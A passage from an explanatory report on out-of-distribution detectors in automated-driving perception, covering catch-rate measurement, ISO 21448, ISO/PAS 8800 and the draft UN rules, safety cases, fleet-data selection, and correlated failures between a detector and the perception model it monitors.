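A manufacturer could also collect perception failures from its vehicles and count how many the detector had flagged. Nobody would have to list the conditions in advance, because the failures would come from real driving. If the detector had flagged 60 of 100 randomly chosen failures, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would be about 50% to 69%. The manufacturer would also need to measure how often the detector raises alarms on ordinary drives, because a detector could catch every failure by flagging everything.

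The failures used to test the detector have to come from a source that does not depend on it. If cars upload recordings only after an alarm, every failure in the collection will have an alarm, and the detector will appear to have missed none. Crashes, driver takeovers, disagreements with lidar and randomly chosen drives with human labels are better sources, although each favours certain failures. A crash report, for example, is unlikely to include a tyre that the car failed to detect but happened not to hit.

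The US inquiry into Tesla's visibility alarm starts from crashes, which can't provide a catch rate. Even a good fleet study would cover only the conditions the fleet had met, and a change such as a new type of vehicle on the road could make its results outdated.

### What standards and regulations ask for

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle is broken, such as a perception model failing in glare. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) explains that the standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are safe. Harmful conditions that nobody has listed belong in the unknown and unsafe area.

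ISO/PAS 8800 supplements it for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) interprets the document as calling for processes to manage unpredictable behaviour on OOD inputs. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, developers must generate artificial edge cases to look for gaps in the data and the model, but ISO/PAS 8800 does not prescribe how to verify the result. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says the document assumes that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into target error rates for the AI component. On these accounts, a manufacturer has to manage the risk from unfamiliar inputs, but ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a required miss rate for a detector.

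UN News (2026) reported in June that the UN forum for vehicle regulations had adopted a new framework for automated driving, which consists of a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185. The global technical regulation takes effect only through national rules, and Regulation No. 185 was still a draft in early October 2026. According to a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

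*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft technical regulation as based on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, instead of a single performance figure. According to Sidley, manufacturers must describe the ODD, including its geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and traffic. They must also monitor vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) gives a similar outline of the draft, with no separate heading for unfamiliar inputs.

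Recognising the boundary of the ODD is a narrower duty than detecting unfamiliar inputs. A map and a rain sensor may be enough to show that a car is leaving its permitted area or weather, but they can't show that the model has never learned the object ahead. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) illustrates ISO/PAS 8800 with a module that performs the narrower duty by detecting whether the vehicle is inside a geofence.

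The two duties can diverge under draft UN guidance. *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), an entry on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, summarises a proposal that a manufacturer moving into a new area might not have to change the ODD. The area would have to lie within the ODD's existing bounds, and the manufacturer would have to have considered the conditions there. A city with the same kinds of road, weather and traffic law could meet this test even if its vehicles and buildings differ from those in the perception model's training data. To help it consider the conditions, the manufacturer could run a detector on recordings from the city before starting the service there.

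European texts also emphasize the ODD. In its draft type-approval annexes, the European Commission (2021) asked for the ODD, including the member states and areas where assessors had checked the system against local traffic rules. The driver-assistance rules published by EUR-Lex describe an automated driving system as able to manage every situation "reasonably expected" within its ODD, which excludes conditions that nobody could reasonably have expected.

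The safety case could still create a duty to detect unfamiliar inputs. If a manufacturer argues that its car is safe in unforeseen conditions because a detector will raise an alarm, the manufacturer has to support that claim. The UN rules may also become more specific. Japan has raised unknown scenarios, among other topics, for end-to-end driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the UN working group has asked for permission to draft amendments by January 2029.

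### The detector's place in a safety case

Hodge and colleagues review what OOD detection can contribute to a safety case at each stage of a system's life. During design, a detector can search recordings for scenes that the training data barely cover. Developers can then collect more data. They can also narrow the requirements or the ODD, which Hodge and colleagues say engineers currently do.

This use is sound when the detector flags scenes, because a person can look at them. The absence of flags is much weaker evidence. If scooter riders and pedestrians have nearly the same features, a person can't learn from the detector that scooters are missing from the training data. Reconstruction error, which a published safety case for pedestrian emergency braking relies on, has a similar weakness. According to Hodge and colleagues, it is less accurate near the boundary of the distribution. Filling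 the gaps with generated images may not help, since the generator can repeat the biases of the existing data.

Hodge and colleagues also recommend measurable requirements for detectors, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate. Such a requirement means little unless it also specifies the OOD data, because a detector could catch 95% of unfamiliar images in a test that used only pictures of kitchens. An evaluator can check a more specific requirement, such as catching 95% of fog banks with a visibility below 150 m within three seconds, with at most one false alarm an hour.

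The safety case can rely on the alarm during operation in the conditions where it passed such a test. For slight or unlisted changes, a cautious manufacturer would assume that the alarm will not go off and show that the remaining risk is still acceptable, for example because a different sensor covers the same hazard. If the alarm did go off, it would add safety beyond what the safety case relies on.

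Weak detection matters least when a manufacturer uses the detector to choose fleet recordings for labelling and retraining. Suppose one fleet image in 1,000 comes from an unfamiliar condition, and the manufacturer can label 10,000 images. It can choose them at random, or it can set a score threshold that only 0.1% of familiar images exceed and choose from the images above it. The table uses the earlier bell curves, whose means are d standard deviations apart.

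| Selection | Unfamiliar images among the 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Random | 10 |
| Detector, d = 0.5 | 48 |
| Detector, d = 1 | 180 |
| Detector, d = 3 | about 3,200 |

With d = 0.5, the detector misses more than 99% of the unfamiliar images at this threshold, but it still supplies almost five times as many as random selection would. A miss during selection is less serious than a missed alarm on the road, because another car may encounter the same condition later. The manufacturer should still label some random images, because conditions that the detector scores as familiar would otherwise hardly ever enter the training data.

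After retraining the model, the manufacturer also has to refit the detector, which will otherwise keep flagging conditions the model has learned. Hodge and colleagues say the safety case and the ODD may also need an update.

### When the detector and the model fail together

A detector protects a car only if it works when the perception model does not. The chance of an error without an alarm is

P(error and no alarm) = P(error) × P(no alarm | error)

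Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of unfamiliar scenes and the detector fails to flag 20% of unfamiliar scenes. If these failures are independent, the model is wrong and the detector raises no alarm in 2% of unfamiliar scenes. If the detector instead misses 80% of the scenes the model gets wrong, that figure is 8%, even though the detector's overall miss rate can still be 20%. Benchmarks usually report only the overall miss rate.

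A detector that uses the same features as the perception model is likely to fail when the model does. For example, if a scooter rider's features match a pedestrian's, the model may misclassify the rider and the detector may miss the error. Hodge and colleagues note that a detector built into the model is efficient but closely tied to the model's performance, whereas a separate detector can make independent predictions.

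A separate network doesn't remove the problem if both systems learn from the same data. Suppose annotators labelled 1,000 scooter riders as pedestrians. The model would learn the wrong label, and a detector fitted to the same images would treat scooter riders as familiar, whatever features it used. Hodge and colleagues cite tests of 20 detectors by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, in which unreliable labels clearly reduced detection performance. Many of the detectors could not separate misclassified familiar images from OOD ones. A shared camera is another weakness, because neither network can detect a pedestrian whom glare has completely hidden.

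A proposed amendment to the UN rules, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), covers how an automated system responds to failures, including through redundancy and diversity of systems. If a second network is trained on the same images as the first, counting the networks overstates their diversity. Measuring how often the second network misses the first one's errors would show how much diversity it adds.

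Schmidt and colleagues' foggy *Lost and Found* images show that fog can impair obstacle detection and still be hard to detect. At a visibility of 600 m, the average precision of U3HS in finding obstacle pixels fell from 55.8% to 51.7%, and its FPR95 rose from 26% to 45%. The fog detector, which used features from the same network, had an AUROC of only 0.605 at that visibility. A car with this system could become worse at flagging a lost tyre without detecting the fog. P2F did not have this problem, since its average precision rose slightly, from 66.6% to 67.6%.
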